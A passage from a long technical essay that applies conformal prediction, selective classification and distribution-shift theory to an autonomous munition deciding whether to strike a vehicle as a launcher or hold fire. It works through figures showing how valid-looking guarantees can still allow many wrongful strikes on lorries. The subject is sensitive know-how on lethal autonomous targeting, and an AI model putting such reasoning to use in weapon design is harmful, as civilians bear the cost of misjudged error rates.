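An army that buys such a weapon would therefore have to test the ranking as well as the accuracy. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser's doctoral thesis (2025), shows that an adversary can manipulate a model's uncertainty signals to hide errors or deny service while the model's accuracy stays high, so an ordinary accuracy test could miss the tampering.

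The gap is an incomplete guide for a weapon because it counts striking a lorry and missing a launcher as equally bad. Rabanser and Papernot leave unequal costs to future work. Until then, a supplier could report a much smaller gap after improving only the ranking of the doubtful lorries, which the munition was never going to strike.

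## Conformal prediction as a rule for holding fire

Whereas a selective classifier gives one label or none, conformal prediction gives a set of labels, built to contain the true label with a probability that the user chooses. For the launcher-hunting munition the set could be {launcher}, {lorry} or both, which suggests striking on {launcher} and abstaining when both labels remain. The guarantee holds for any recogniser, however poor. But it covers the error rate across all the vehicles that the munition sees, not the error rate among the few that it strikes, which is the one that matters to a lorry driver.

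Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered conformal prediction in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). The full version tries each possible label for a new case and retrains the model with that label added. The split version keeps the trained model fixed and uses a separate calibration set, so the computation on board the weapon takes almost no time.

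### From scores to a set of labels

Suppose that the calibration set has n = 999 vehicles and the army accepts an error level α of 1 per cent. Split conformal prediction then runs as follows:

1. Give each calibration vehicle a score that is high when the recogniser did badly on it. One choice is one minus the probability that the recogniser gave to the true label, so a launcher with a launcher probability of 0.8 scores 0.2.
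2. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 1,000 × 0.99, so the cut-off is the 990th smallest score. Say it is 0.93.
3. For a new vehicle, try each label in turn and work out the score that the vehicle would have if that label were true. Keep every label whose score is no higher than 0.93.

A label stays in the set if the recogniser gives it a probability of at least 0.07, so "lorry" drops out only when the probability of "launcher" exceeds 0.93.

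| Launcher probability | Label set | Munition's action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | {lorry} | fly on |
| 0.60 | {launcher, lorry} | abstain |
| 0.91 | {launcher, lorry} | abstain |
| 0.97 | {launcher} | strike |

In flight, this is an ordinary threshold of 0.93. What conformal prediction adds is a way of getting that figure from data.

The procedure sets the threshold so that about 1 per cent of sets are wrong, so a better recogniser leads to a lower threshold and about as many wrong sets as before. If a better recogniser gets only five of the 999 calibration vehicles wrong, the 990th smallest score is below 0.5, perhaps 0.4, and the munition strikes anything with a launcher probability of 0.6 or more. A vehicle with a launcher probability between 0.4 and 0.6 gets an empty set, and the munition should abstain on that too. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) cites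 a proof that, when scores vary continuously, the error rate is at least α − 1/(n + 1), which is 0.9 per cent here.

An army that wants fewer mistakes has to lower α, but the size of the calibration set limits how low α can usefully go. With 999 calibration scores, any α below 0.1 per cent makes the cut-off in step 2 the 1,000th smallest score, which does not exist. The cut-off is then infinite, so both labels always stay in the set and the munition never strikes.

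The choice of score affects how useful the sets are but not whether they are valid. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes two alternatives to the score in step 1. One adds up the class probabilities from the most likely class downwards, and the other also penalises very large sets. The paper stresses the need for realistic tests in high-stakes uses. For a munition, that would mean testing on pictures of partly hidden vehicles taken with its own camera.

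### Why the sets are valid

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same distribution satisfy this assumption.

The proof ranks the new vehicle's score under its true label among the 999 calibration scores. If the cases are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 positions. The true label is in the set exactly when its score is at or below the cut-off, which happens exactly when that score is one of the lowest 990. The probability of this is 990/1,000, or 99 per cent. Jin and Ren (2024) make the same argument in *Confidence on the Focal* by fixing the unordered collection of cases, so that chance determines only which of them is the new one.

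Statisticians call this property "coverage", but "set validity" avoids confusion with the share of inputs that a selective classifier answers, which is also called coverage. The proof does not assume that the recogniser is accurate, so even one that assigned probabilities at random would produce valid sets, though nearly all of them would contain both labels.

The 99 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new vehicles. An army calibrates once, so its own error rate may be higher than 1 per cent. With 999 independent calibration cases and continuous scores, about one calibration set in twenty gives a cut-off with a true error rate above 1.6 per cent.

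### Valid sets and wrongful strikes

If the sets are wrong for 1 per cent of all vehicles and only 5 per cent get the set {launcher}, all the errors might fall among that 5 per cent. Up to 20 per cent of strikes could then be wrong while the sets remain valid.

The share of strikes that hit lorries can be much higher than the share of sets that are wrong, as the district with 5 launchers and 500 lorries shows. Suppose the army had calibrated on districts with the same mix of vehicles, the munition still struck 4 launchers and 5 lorries, and the set for every other vehicle contained the true label. Then 500 of the 505 sets, or 99.0 per cent, are correct. The sets are therefore valid at the 1 per cent level, but five of the nine strikes still hit lorries.

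In *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022), Jin and Candès found the same thing in real data. They wanted to pick out molecules that act on an HIV target from a collection in which only 3 per cent do. They built conformal sets and selected every molecule whose set was {active}. At the 90 per cent level, about 80 per cent of the selected molecules were inactive, and at the 99 per cent level, more than 35 per cent were. The sets were still valid at both levels, because most contained both labels and so couldn't be wrong.

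Rarity makes this worse, but the problem also occurs in CIFAR-10, where all classes are equally common. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) reports an acceptable error rate over all its pictures but an unacceptably high one among those selected because their prediction set had a single label. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns more generally that validity can fall far below the nominal rate among cases singled out as interesting.

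Jin and Ren describe a proposal for disease diagnosis that resembles the munition's rule. It calls in a human when the label set is too large, and so implicitly approves the small sets. They point out that more than a fraction α of those approved sets may miss the true disease status.

One partial remedy is to calibrate each class separately with Mondrian conformal prediction, an older method that Jin and Ren generalise. The army would compute the cut-off for the label "lorry" from calibration lorries alone. On average, at most 1 per cent of lorries would then get a set without "lorry" in it. This protects lorry drivers as a group better than a guarantee over all vehicles, because good results on launchers can't offset errors on lorries. It still doesn't limit the share of strikes that go wrong. In the district, 1 per cent of 500 lorries is five, the same number that the munition hit.

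### Conformal selection

Jin and Candès's conformal selection bounds the false discovery rate, which here is the expected share of lorries among the vehicles the munition selects. The method needs a calibration set, a batch of m new vehicles, and a target rate q, which the army chooses.

Each new vehicle first gets a p-value, a number that is small when the evidence against "lorry" is strong. With the score that Jin and Candès recommend for two classes, and leaving ties aside, it is

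p = (1 + number of calibration lorries with a higher launcher score) / (n + 1).

The software then finds the largest number k such that at least k vehicles have p-values no greater than qk/m, and selects those vehicles. This is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard tool for running many statistical tests at once. It is less strict than selecting only vehicles with p-values below q/m. In the HIV data, it found far more of the active molecules than the stricter rule did, while keeping the false discovery rate almost exactly at the target level.

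The proof assumes that the calibration and new cases are independent draws from one distribution, or satisfy a form of exchangeability. The method also needs enough calibration data to make very small p-values possible. If the army sets q at 10 per cent and the munition is to select 4 of the 505 vehicles in the district, each of the four must have a p-value no greater than 0.1 × 4/505, or about 0.0008. With 999 calibration vehicles the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so no set of four can qualify. With 9,999, a vehicle can qualify if no more than six calibration lorries outscored it. At a target of 0.1 per cent, the army would need about 126,000 calibration vehicles, and no lorry among them could outscore any of the four.

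Even with the data, the guarantee suits a munition poorly. The software needs the whole batch before it selects anything, and by then the launchers may have moved. Online versions decide case by case, but the one in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) assumes that the true label typically becomes known after each decision. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (2026) likewise deals with rules that use earlier outcomes. A munition does not receive the true labels of vehicles it flew past.

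If the munition tests a single vehicle (m = 1), it strikes when p is at most q. Jin and Candès prove that the chance that the vehicle is both a lorry and selected is then at most q. Like set validity, this bound is over all vehicles, so if strikes are rare, the share of strikes that are wrongful can be many times q.

If each flight is treated as a batch, the false discovery rate counts a flight on which the software selects nothing as having no errors. If the munition finds something to strike on one flight in ten, a rate of 1 per cent over all flights means that the share of lorries among the selected vehicles can average up to 10 per cent over the flights with a strike.

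### Validity after selection

Once the munition selects a vehicle for its high launcher score, that vehicle is no longer exchangeable with the full set of 999 calibration vehicles, most of which scored much lower. Jin and Ren therefore take the conformal cut-off only from a reference set, which contains the calibration vehicles that would also have been selected if they had swapped places with the new one.

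For a fixed threshold on the launcher score, the reference set is the calibration vehicles that score above it. Jin and Ren prove that, among selected cases, the new label set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. They assume exchangeability and a selection rule that doesn't depend on the order of the calibration cases. Unlike the false discovery rate, this guarantee is useful for a single vehicle.

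The drawback is a smaller calibration set. If 5 per cent of vehicles pass the threshold, only about 50 of the 999 calibration vehicles can be used. At the 1 per cent level, the cut-off would then be the 51st smallest of 50 scores, which does not exist, so every set contains both labels and the munition never strikes. A usable cut-off requires at least 99 vehicles that pass the threshold, and so about 2,000 calibration vehicles in all.

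The new sets may contain only {launcher} for some of the selected vehicles and both labels for others. If the munition strikes only the vehicles with {launcher}, it makes a further selection, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Suppose that 199 reference vehicles include four lorries, with launcher scores of 0.94, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99. The cut-off is the 198th smallest score, or 0.97, and the munition strikes above it. If 40 of the reference launchers also scored above 0.97, one in 41 of the vehicles above the cut-off was a lorry, which is 2.4 per cent instead of 1 per cent. To stay within the guarantee, the army would have to choose a first threshold strict enough that the munition could strike everything above it.

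### Choosing what to bound

So far, a prediction set has been either right or wrong. Conformal risk control instead limits the expected value of any bounded loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. The loss can therefore be larger for a wrongful strike on a lorry with thirty passengers than for one on a lorry with only a driver.

Let the loss for a vehicle be the number of people in it if it is a lorry scoring above the strike threshold, and zero otherwise. Suppose that no lorry carries more than B = 30. Angelopoulos and colleagues take the lowest threshold at which

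(total loss on the calibration set + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Adding B allows for the worst possible result on the new vehicle. With 999 calibration vehicles and α = 0.05 people per vehicle seen, the calibration lorries above the threshold may contain at most 20 people in total. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected number of people wrongly hit per vehicle seen is then at most 0.05. Over the 505 vehicles in the district, that limit still allows about 25 people to be wrongly hit on average. α can't go below 0.03 without a larger calibration set, because B alone adds 0.03 to the bound.

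The share of strikes that go wrong is not such a loss, since it can rise when the threshold rises, as it did with the muddy launchers and the lorries carrying pipes. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that conformal risk control may miss its target by almost any amount when the loss can rise with the threshold. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that control is still possible if the calibration set is large enough compared with the number of thresholds tried.

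In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) instead assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right one and α to an abstention, as in the symmetrical version of Chow's rule. If the average loss is at most α, the error rate among the answers is also at most α. He shows that the chosen threshold keeps the average loss to at most α + β, where β depends on how much the result changes when one calibration case is removed.

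On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90 per cent accuracy among the answers given, Angelopoulos estimated β at 0.006 by resampling the calibration data. Accuracy was just under 90 per cent without the correction and slightly above it with the correction. He leaves to future work a proof that such estimates are reliable.

A small β is less reassuring for a system that seldom acts. The charges are averages over all cases, so β must be divided by coverage to give the possible excess error among the cases the system answers. The paper's corollary on accuracy omits this division, though the definition of the charges implies it. For a munition that strikes one vehicle in twenty, a β of 0.006 would become 0.12, or up to twelve wrongful strikes per hundred strikes beyond the target error rate.

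### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) directly bounds the true error rate among the cases a model answers. It guarantees that this rate is at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. This suits an army that calibrates once, because δ limits the chance of choosing a threshold whose true error rate exceeds α. The method assumes independent draws from one distribution, which is somewhat stronger than exchangeability.

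For each candidate threshold, the software tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above α. It rejects the hypothesis and certifies the threshold if a binomial calculation like Geifman and El-Yaniv's shows that seeing so few errors would be sufficiently unlikely if the hypothesis were true.

Geifman and El-Yaniv had to divide δ among the thresholds they tried. Angelopoulos and colleagues can avoid this by fixing the order of the tests in advance. They start with the strictest threshold, work downwards, and stop at the first one that fails. Each test can then use all of δ. For a munition limited to 0.1 per cent wrongful strikes with 95 per cent confidence, about 3,000 accepted cases without an error are enough, instead of 5,600. But the army has to choose the starting threshold carefully. If only 500 calibration vehicles score above it, the first test fails for lack of cases and the procedure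 stops without certifying any threshold.

This guarantee comes closest of these to what a weapon needs, because it concerns the share of strikes that go wrong and does not require a batch of vehicles or feedback. An army would also want to know how often the weapon will act. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) argues that a usable selective system needs a single certificate covering the error among accepted cases, the share of cases accepted and the resulting utility. It derives such a certificate for thresholds chosen from a finite grid.

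Such guarantees do not cover the cases that the system declines. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) produces label sets with guarantees only for the inputs it accepts and leaves the rest to human review or a more specialised model. An operator who receives a doubtful picture from the munition therefore has no statistical assurance about any label sent with it.

### Objects unlike anything in the calibration set

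The two-label rule fails on a tractor, as Chow's rule does, because the prediction set can never include the tractor's true label. For such objects, the munition needs a test of whether the object resembles the calibration vehicles.

Conformal p-values provide one. The engineers choose a measure of unusualness, such as the distance between a picture's features and those of the training pictures. The p-value of a new object is then

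p = (1 + number of calibration cases at least as unusual) / (n + 1).

If the object is exchangeable with the calibration cases, the probability that p is 0.01 or less is at most 1 per cent. With 999 calibration vehicles, the munition would abstain if nine or fewer of them were at least as unusual as the object in view.

The 1 per cent limit applies to false alarms, meaning ordinary vehicles that the test flags as strange. It doesn't limit the share of tractors that pass as ordinary, because the calibration set contains no information about tractors. A limit on that share would be more useful for a weapon, because a tractor that passes may be attacked. A false alarm only makes the weapon miss a launcher, or has no effect if the vehicle was a lorry.

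Angelopoulos and colleagues combined an outlier test with label sets on CIFAR-10. They allowed 5 per cent false alarms and required the label sets to contain the true label for 99 per cent of the pictures that passed the test, with δ at 10 per cent. Using 8,000 pictures for calibration and 2,000 for checking, they kept both error rates at the intended levels. The system also flagged more than 99 per cent of 10,000 shrunken ImageNet pictures as foreign. That result depends on how different the two collections are, and a tractor with a raised loading arm may resemble a launcher much more closely than an ImageNet picture resembles a CIFAR-10 one.

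### Why no method can guarantee each vehicle

All these guarantees are averages over some group, whether all vehicles, all lorries or all strikes. An army might want a label set that has a 99 per cent probability of containing the true label for one particular picture. No method can guarantee this in any useful form without assumptions about the distribution of the data. Jin and Ren cite this result for numerical predictions, where no method that gives intervals of finite length can provide such a guarantee.

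For two labels, the reason is fairly simple. Suppose that a method did achieve 99 per cent for every picture, whatever distribution the pictures came from. Take one picture and the group of vehicles that look almost exactly like it, defined so narrowly that only one vehicle in a million belongs to it. Now compare the usual distribution of vehicles with one that differs only in that every member of this group is a lorry.

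A calibration set of 999 vehicles has about a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no member of the group. It then looks the same in both worlds, so the method gives the same label set in both. The method has to include "lorry" at least 99 per cent of the time in the all-lorry world, so it must include it almost as often in the ordinary world. As the group is made smaller, the minimum rate for the ordinary world rises to 99 per cent as well, and the argument works for practically any picture. The munition could therefore get the set {launcher} no more than 1 per cent of the time, even for a clear view of a launcher with its tubes raised.

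One solution is to assume that vehicles that look alike have similar chances of being launchers, which rules out the all-lorry world. An enemy who disguises launchers as lorries is trying to make that assumption false.

The army can also settle for validity within groups that it defines beforehand, such as vehicles in snow or vehicles under netting. The munition must identify each vehicle's group on board, and at the 1 per cent level each group needs at least 99 calibration vehicles of its own. Ten kinds of terrain, five kinds of weather and four kinds of camouflage make 200 groups, which together need at least 19,800 labelled vehicles. There may be no photographs of vehicles in many of these combinations.

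## What the guarantees are worth when conditions change

The selective and conformal guarantees assume that the vehicles the munition encounters are statistically like the calibration vehicles, which will rarely be true in a war. Some guarantees still hold under some kinds of distribution shift, but each needs its own assumption about what has stayed the same. If an army assumes less, its weapon has to abstain more often.

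### Changed frequencies

The mildest shift changes how common launchers and lorries are but not how either looks, as in the district with 5 launchers and 500 lorries. Statisticians call this label shift. Suppose that a recogniser passes 95 per cent of launchers and 1 per cent of lorries, and that the munition strikes whatever passes. If launchers make up a share π of the vehicles, the share of strikes that hit launchers is

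0.95π / (0.95π + 0.01(1 − π)).

| Launchers among all vehicles | Strikes that hit launchers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 2% | 66% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

The share of strikes that are wrongful rises from one in a hundred when half the vehicles are launchers to one in three when 2 per cent are, although the recogniser works equally well in both places.

The two pass rates stay the same after the change. A conformal guarantee calibrated on lorries alone also still holds, because a limit on the share of lorries that the munition strikes does not depend on how many launchers are nearby. The share of strikes that go wrong varies with the number of launchers, so the army has to recalculate it for each district.

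If the army knows the new mix, it can correct the calibration data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes the method, which weights each calibration case by its class's new share of the mix divided by its old share. If launchers fall from 50 to 2 per cent of the mix, each calibration launcher gets a weight of 0.04 (2/50) and each lorry a weight of 1.96 (98/50). With the corrected data, the army can see that its threshold is too low. To keep wrongful strikes to 1 per cent of strikes while still passing 95 per cent of launchers, the recogniser could pass only about one lorry in 5,000 instead of one in 100.

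The army can estimate the share of launchers, π, from pictures of unidentified vehicles. Suppose a reconnaissance drone films 10,000 vehicles in the district and the recogniser passes 288 of them. Setting 0.95π + 0.01(1 − π) equal to 0.0288 gives π = 0.02, or about 2 per cent.

A weapon could meet this requirement, provided that lorries in the district look like those in the calibration set. But the army can't confirm that they do from the count of 288. The district might have no launchers, and 2.88 per cent of its lorries might pass because builders there carry stacks of pipe. The drone would again count 288, and the army would again conclude that two strikes in three will hit launchers, when every strike would hit a lorry.

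### Changed appearance, unchanged labels

Under covariate shift, some kinds of picture become more common, but the probability that a given picture shows a launcher stays the same. For example, the munition may encounter vehicles in snow more often than they appeared in the engineers' photographs, but a particular view of launch tubes in snow is still just as likely to show a launcher.

This assumption usually conflicts with the one for changed frequencies. When launchers become rarer, an ambiguous picture becomes more likely to show a lorry, so the probability attached to that picture changes. The two assumptions are compatible only where the picture leaves no doubt about what the vehicle is. An army must therefore know which kind of shift it faces before it corrects for either, and in a real campaign both may happen at once.

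Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, show how to restore set validity. Their method needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a given picture is under the new conditions than under the old ones. It weights each calibration vehicle by this ratio and takes the cut-off from the weighted scores, so a vehicle that looks like those in the new district counts for more. Split conformal prediction counts every calibration vehicle equally.

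Suppose the calibration set has 900 vehicles on bare ground and 100 in snow, and half the vehicles in the new district are in snow. If snow is the only difference, each bare-ground vehicle gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each snow vehicle gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The software adds up the weights from the lowest score upwards, and the cut-off is the score at which the running total reaches 99 per cent of the total weight. That total includes the weight of the new vehicle, whose score the method treats as infinite.

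That last detail makes the munition abstain on unfamiliar pictures. The calibration weights in this example add up to 1,000. A picture more than about ten times as common in the new district as in the calibration data has a weight above about 10, so it accounts for more than 1 per cent of the total. No finite score then reaches 99 per cent, so the set contains both labels and the munition holds fire.

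The price is a smaller calibration set in effect. A rule of thumb that Tibshirani and colleagues use gives the effective size as

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size for the 1,000 vehicles here is 360. If every vehicle in the new district stood in snow, it would be 100, because the 900 vehicles in the sample that were not in snow would have a weight of zero.

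Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, each with five features. They aimed for 90 per cent validity and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits of the data. Without a shift, ordinary conformal prediction achieved 90.2 per cent. When they resampled the test data to create a shift, validity fell to 82.2 per cent, and weighting by the true ratio raised it to 90.8 per cent. Validity then varied more between splits than it had without the shift, entirely because the effective sample size was smaller.

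In that test, the researchers knew the true ratio because they had created the shift. An army would have to estimate it, which it could do by training a second model to tell old pictures from unlabelled pictures of the new district. If this model gives a picture a probability of 0.8 of being new, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, up to a constant that cancels out. On the aerofoil data, two such models each gave 91.0 per cent validity.

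Five features are far fewer than the pixels in a camera picture, and Tibshirani and colleagues say that ratios are difficult to estimate when there are many features. The second model may learn to tell the two sets apart perfectly, perhaps from a slight tint in the newer camera. If it estimates a probability of exactly 1, the ratio is infinite. One of Tibshirani and colleagues' models did this in about 2 per cent of cases, so they limited its estimates to between 0.01 and 0.99.

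With the same limits and a perfect separation, every new picture would have a weight of 99 and every calibration vehicle a weight of about 0.01. Even with 1,000 calibration vehicles, the new picture would account for about 90 per cent of the total weight, so the munition would abstain on everything because of a tint unrelated to launchers.

Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a way around this when a simple variable causes the shift. If the only change is the share of vehicles in snow, and those vehicles look as they did before, the army can estimate that share and ignore the pixels, as in the example above. This is practical for weather and terrain, but it doesn't cover new camouflage, which changes how vehicles look in every kind of weather.

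The restored guarantee still applies to all vehicles taken together, rather than specifically to those the munition strikes. One way to get a guarantee for the strikes is to start with rejection sampling, which *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares with weighting. The army keeps each calibration case with a probability proportional to its ratio, so that the remaining cases resemble draws from the new district. It can then apply Learn then Test to those cases to bound the error rate among strikes.

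The thinning can remove most of the data. In the 2026 paper's example, one group of inputs has become about 21 times as common and all others are almost as common as before. Rejection sampling then keeps about one case in 21, and according to the paper, any bound scaled by the largest ratio treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller. Certifying a limit of 0.1 per cent wrongful strikes took about 3,000 accepted cases without an error. With a largest ratio of 21, it would take about 63,000 accepted cases before the thinning, assuming that the munition strikes the same share of vehicles in both places.

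The method also requires that any picture that could occur in the new district could also have occurred in the old one. Weighting cannot help with a vehicle that could never have appeared under the calibration conditions.

### A shift of limited size

An army may not know how conditions have changed but may be willing to assume that they have not changed much. The usual measure of the change is the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with nothing in common. A distance of 0.2 means one could turn the old stream of vehicles into the new one by replacing one vehicle in five.

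In the worst case, all the replacements get wrong sets, so validity can fall by at most the distance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) also shows this. With a distance of 0.2, for example, validity of 99 per cent would stay at or above 79 per cent. The bound holds for any change of that size, including a change in what a given picture means.

With 79 per cent validity, the sets may be wrong for 21 per cent of vehicles. A munition that strikes only 5 per cent of the vehicles it sees could therefore hit a lorry with every strike.

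The bound can also greatly understate the validity of the sets. Going from 50 to 2 per cent launchers is a shift of 0.48, which reduces the guaranteed validity from 99 to 51 per cent. Suppose that the sets are wrong for 1 per cent of launchers and 1 per cent of lorries. True validity then stays at 99 per cent whatever the mix, but a third of the strikes go wrong with the pass rates given above, so a commander can learn little about the strikes from either the guaranteed or the true validity.

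*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) refines the bound by letting the user weight the calibration cases. The loss of validity is at most a weighted sum of total-variation distances, so it is small if the heavily weighted cases come from conditions close to the new ones. An army could weight last week's pictures heavily and last year's lightly, but it would then need enough recent pictures with confirmed labels, which are the hardest to get during a war.

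The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance sometimes gives a more useful bound than total variation because it compares only how often scores fall below each possible cut-off, which is all that a conformal set depends on. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example in which the total-variation bound allows a loss of more than 100 per cent, and so guarantees nothing, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound supports 90 per cent validity in the limit of large samples. But the scores being compared are those of the true labels, so the army would have to identify vehicles in the new district to measure the distribution of scores there. It could then recalibrate instead of relying on the bound.

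Pictures without labels are not enough to show that the total-variation distance is small. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls estimating it impractical without the densities of the two distributions. A more basic problem is that a test on the pictures can prove that the shift is large but not that it is small, because a better test might find a difference that the first one missed. For example, if a test passes 30 per cent of the old pictures and 70 per cent of the new ones, the distance must be at least 0.4, but it could be larger. An army that relies on a limit of 0.2 is therefore relying on somebody's judgement that the distance is no greater than that.

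### Continuing drift

If conditions keep changing, a system can correct itself as it learns how its earlier decisions turned out, as in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès. According to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025), their online variant handles arbitrary and unknown shifts, but its guarantee is weaker because validity holds only on average over the stream of data.

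A basic rule of this kind keeps a working error level, a, and builds the label set for each vehicle at that level. Once the true label is known, it updates

a ← a + γ(α − e),

where α is the target, e is 1 if the set was wrong and 0 if it was right, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.005, a wrong set lowers a by 0.00495 and a right one raises it by 0.00005. The sets grow larger and more cautious after a mistake and slowly shrink again afterwards.

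When a is zero or below, the set contains both labels, so it can't be wrong and a can't fall further. So if a starts at 0.01, it never drops below −0.005. Each wrong set lowers a by as much as 99 right ones raise it, so after T vehicles there can be at most 0.01T + 3 wrong sets. This requires no assumption about the data except that each vehicle is a launcher or a lorry, so it holds even if an enemy picks the vehicles.

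The rule allows 13 wrong sets over 1,000 vehicles. If the weapons strike 50 of those vehicles, all 13 errors could be wrongful strikes, or 26 per cent of the strikes. The errors could also all fall in one afternoon, after a long run of easy vehicles.

The rule also needs the true label after each decision, and a munition can get one only for the vehicle it struck. The strike destroys the munition, so only the next munition can use the label. Somebody must also inspect the wreck, which may take days and may not show what the vehicle was.

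An army could apply the same arithmetic to strikes alone, across a whole fleet, and would then need feedback only on strikes. The level a would determine how strict the threshold is, and no munition would strike while a was zero or below. After T strikes, at most 0.01T + 3 could be wrongful. This bound limits the share of strikes that go wrong and requires no assumption about the district.

But the fleet would learn only from its strikes, and the wrongful ones would kill lorry drivers. Three wrongful strikes at the start would push *a* below zero, and the weapons would then never strike again, because without strikes there is no feedback to raise it. Delay is also a problem, because if twenty munitions attack before anyone has inspected the first wreck, all twenty strikes may be wrongful before the rule reacts.

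### Arbitrary shift

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allow the new conditions to differ from the old ones in any way at all, except that the correct label for each picture must stay the same. They call their framework PQ learning, after P, the distribution of the training pictures, and Q, the distribution of the new ones. The learner receives labelled pictures from P and unlabelled pictures from Q. It returns a recogniser and a region of pictures on which the recogniser may answer. With high probability, two quantities must then be small:

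- the share of all vehicles under the new conditions that the recogniser accepts and mislabels;
- the share of vehicles under the old conditions that it rejects.

A limit on rejections under the new conditions would be more useful, but no method can provide one, because if nothing in the new district resembles the training data, the right response may be to reject everything.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, chooses the region like this:

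1. Train a recogniser on the labelled pictures.
2. Among the other candidate recognisers, look for a rival that agrees with it on all the labelled pictures but disagrees on a noticeable share of the new pictures that it still accepts.
3. Reject every picture on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until there is no such rival.

To prove that few errors remain, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that some candidate labels every picture correctly. This perfect recogniser agrees with the trained one on all the labelled pictures. If the trained one still mislabelled a noticeable share of the accepted new pictures, the perfect one would be a rival, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejections under the old conditions stay rare because the algorithm never rejects a training picture, and other pictures from the same source tend to fall in the region it accepts.

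Rejectron needs the new, unlabelled pictures. Suppose the recogniser gives an unfamiliar model of lorry the same high score as an ordinary launcher, and a convoy of 200 of these lorries enters the district. A selection rule that judges pictures one at a time will accept them all. With the unlabelled pictures, Rejectron can find a rival recogniser that classifies these vehicles as lorries, and it then rejects the whole group.

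SelectiveNet has no such protection. In an experiment with handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues filled half the test set with slightly altered copies of pictures that a classifier had got wrong, and SelectiveNet failed on them. A simple version of their own method, which trains a model to tell old pictures from new ones and rejects those that are clearly new, kept both errors and unnecessary rejections low.

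The formal bound, on the other hand, requires enormous amounts of data. With n labelled and n unlabelled pictures, it limits rejections under the old conditions to ε* and errors under the new ones to 2ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

Here δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the candidate recognisers are. It is the largest number of pictures they could label in every possible way. A linear rule based on nine measurements has a VC dimension of 10, and deep networks are far more flexible.

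Even for that linear rule, with a million pictures of each kind and δ at 5 per cent, the bound allows errors on 6.8 per cent of vehicles. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 7.5 billion pictures of each kind. These are worst-case figures, and a real system may do much better. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some sets of candidates, no method can make errors and rejections shrink faster than √(d/n), so a better algorithm can't remove the problem in general.

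The guarantee limits errors as a share of all vehicles, not of the vehicles the munition accepts, so it is weakest where the shift is greatest. If the limit is 1 per cent and the district is so unfamiliar that the munition accepts only 2 per cent of vehicles, up to half of its answers may be wrong.

The share of vehicles rejected under the new conditions is at most the share rejected under the old ones plus the total-variation distance between the two distributions of pictures. At a distance of 0.9, the munition may refuse more than nine vehicles in ten. Goldwasser and colleagues give a more useful limit for familiar pictures. If the system rejects 1 per cent of vehicles under the old conditions, and pictures in snow have become at most five times as common, rejected snow pictures make up at most 5 per cent of vehicles in the new district. No similar limit exists for pictures that never appeared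 before.

An army could get the unlabelled pictures by sending a reconnaissance drone first. The guarantee would then cover vehicles like the ones the drone filmed. If the enemy changed its camouflage that night, the army would need new pictures and a new region.

A second version of the guarantee covers an enemy who may know the recogniser and the algorithm before choosing what to show the drone, and who can replace as many of the test pictures as it likes. This version still limits errors within that batch, as well as rejections of the pictures the enemy left alone. But it covers only that batch, so the weapons would have to wait for the whole batch, as with conformal selection.

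The assumption that some candidate labels every picture correctly is harder to meet. It fails when a tarpaulin makes a launcher and a lorry look identical. Goldwasser and colleagues also study the case where the best candidate is wrong on a share η of vehicles under both sets of conditions. In general, no method can then keep both the error rate and the rejection rate below √(η/8), which is about 3.5 per cent when η is 1 per cent. Weapons that are supposed to make at most one wrongful strike in a thousand would need a recogniser that was already close to perfect under the new conditions.

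PQ learning also doesn't cover a change in the correct label for a picture. If an army starts to carry launchers inside ordinary delivery lorries, a picture that used to show a harmless vehicle may now show a target, and no number of unlabelled pictures will reveal this.

Where training data leave out part of the population, Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more diverse data, even at greater expense, or in some cases not using machine learning at all. For the munition, collecting more diverse data would mean photographing lorries from the region where it will fly before relying on it to abstain on them.

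### Accepting or refusing a whole district

Software could reject an entire set of conditions instead of individual vehicles. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) describes one such framework, called testable distribution shift, by Klivans and colleagues. The learner examines unlabelled data from the new conditions and may abstain from all predictions there.

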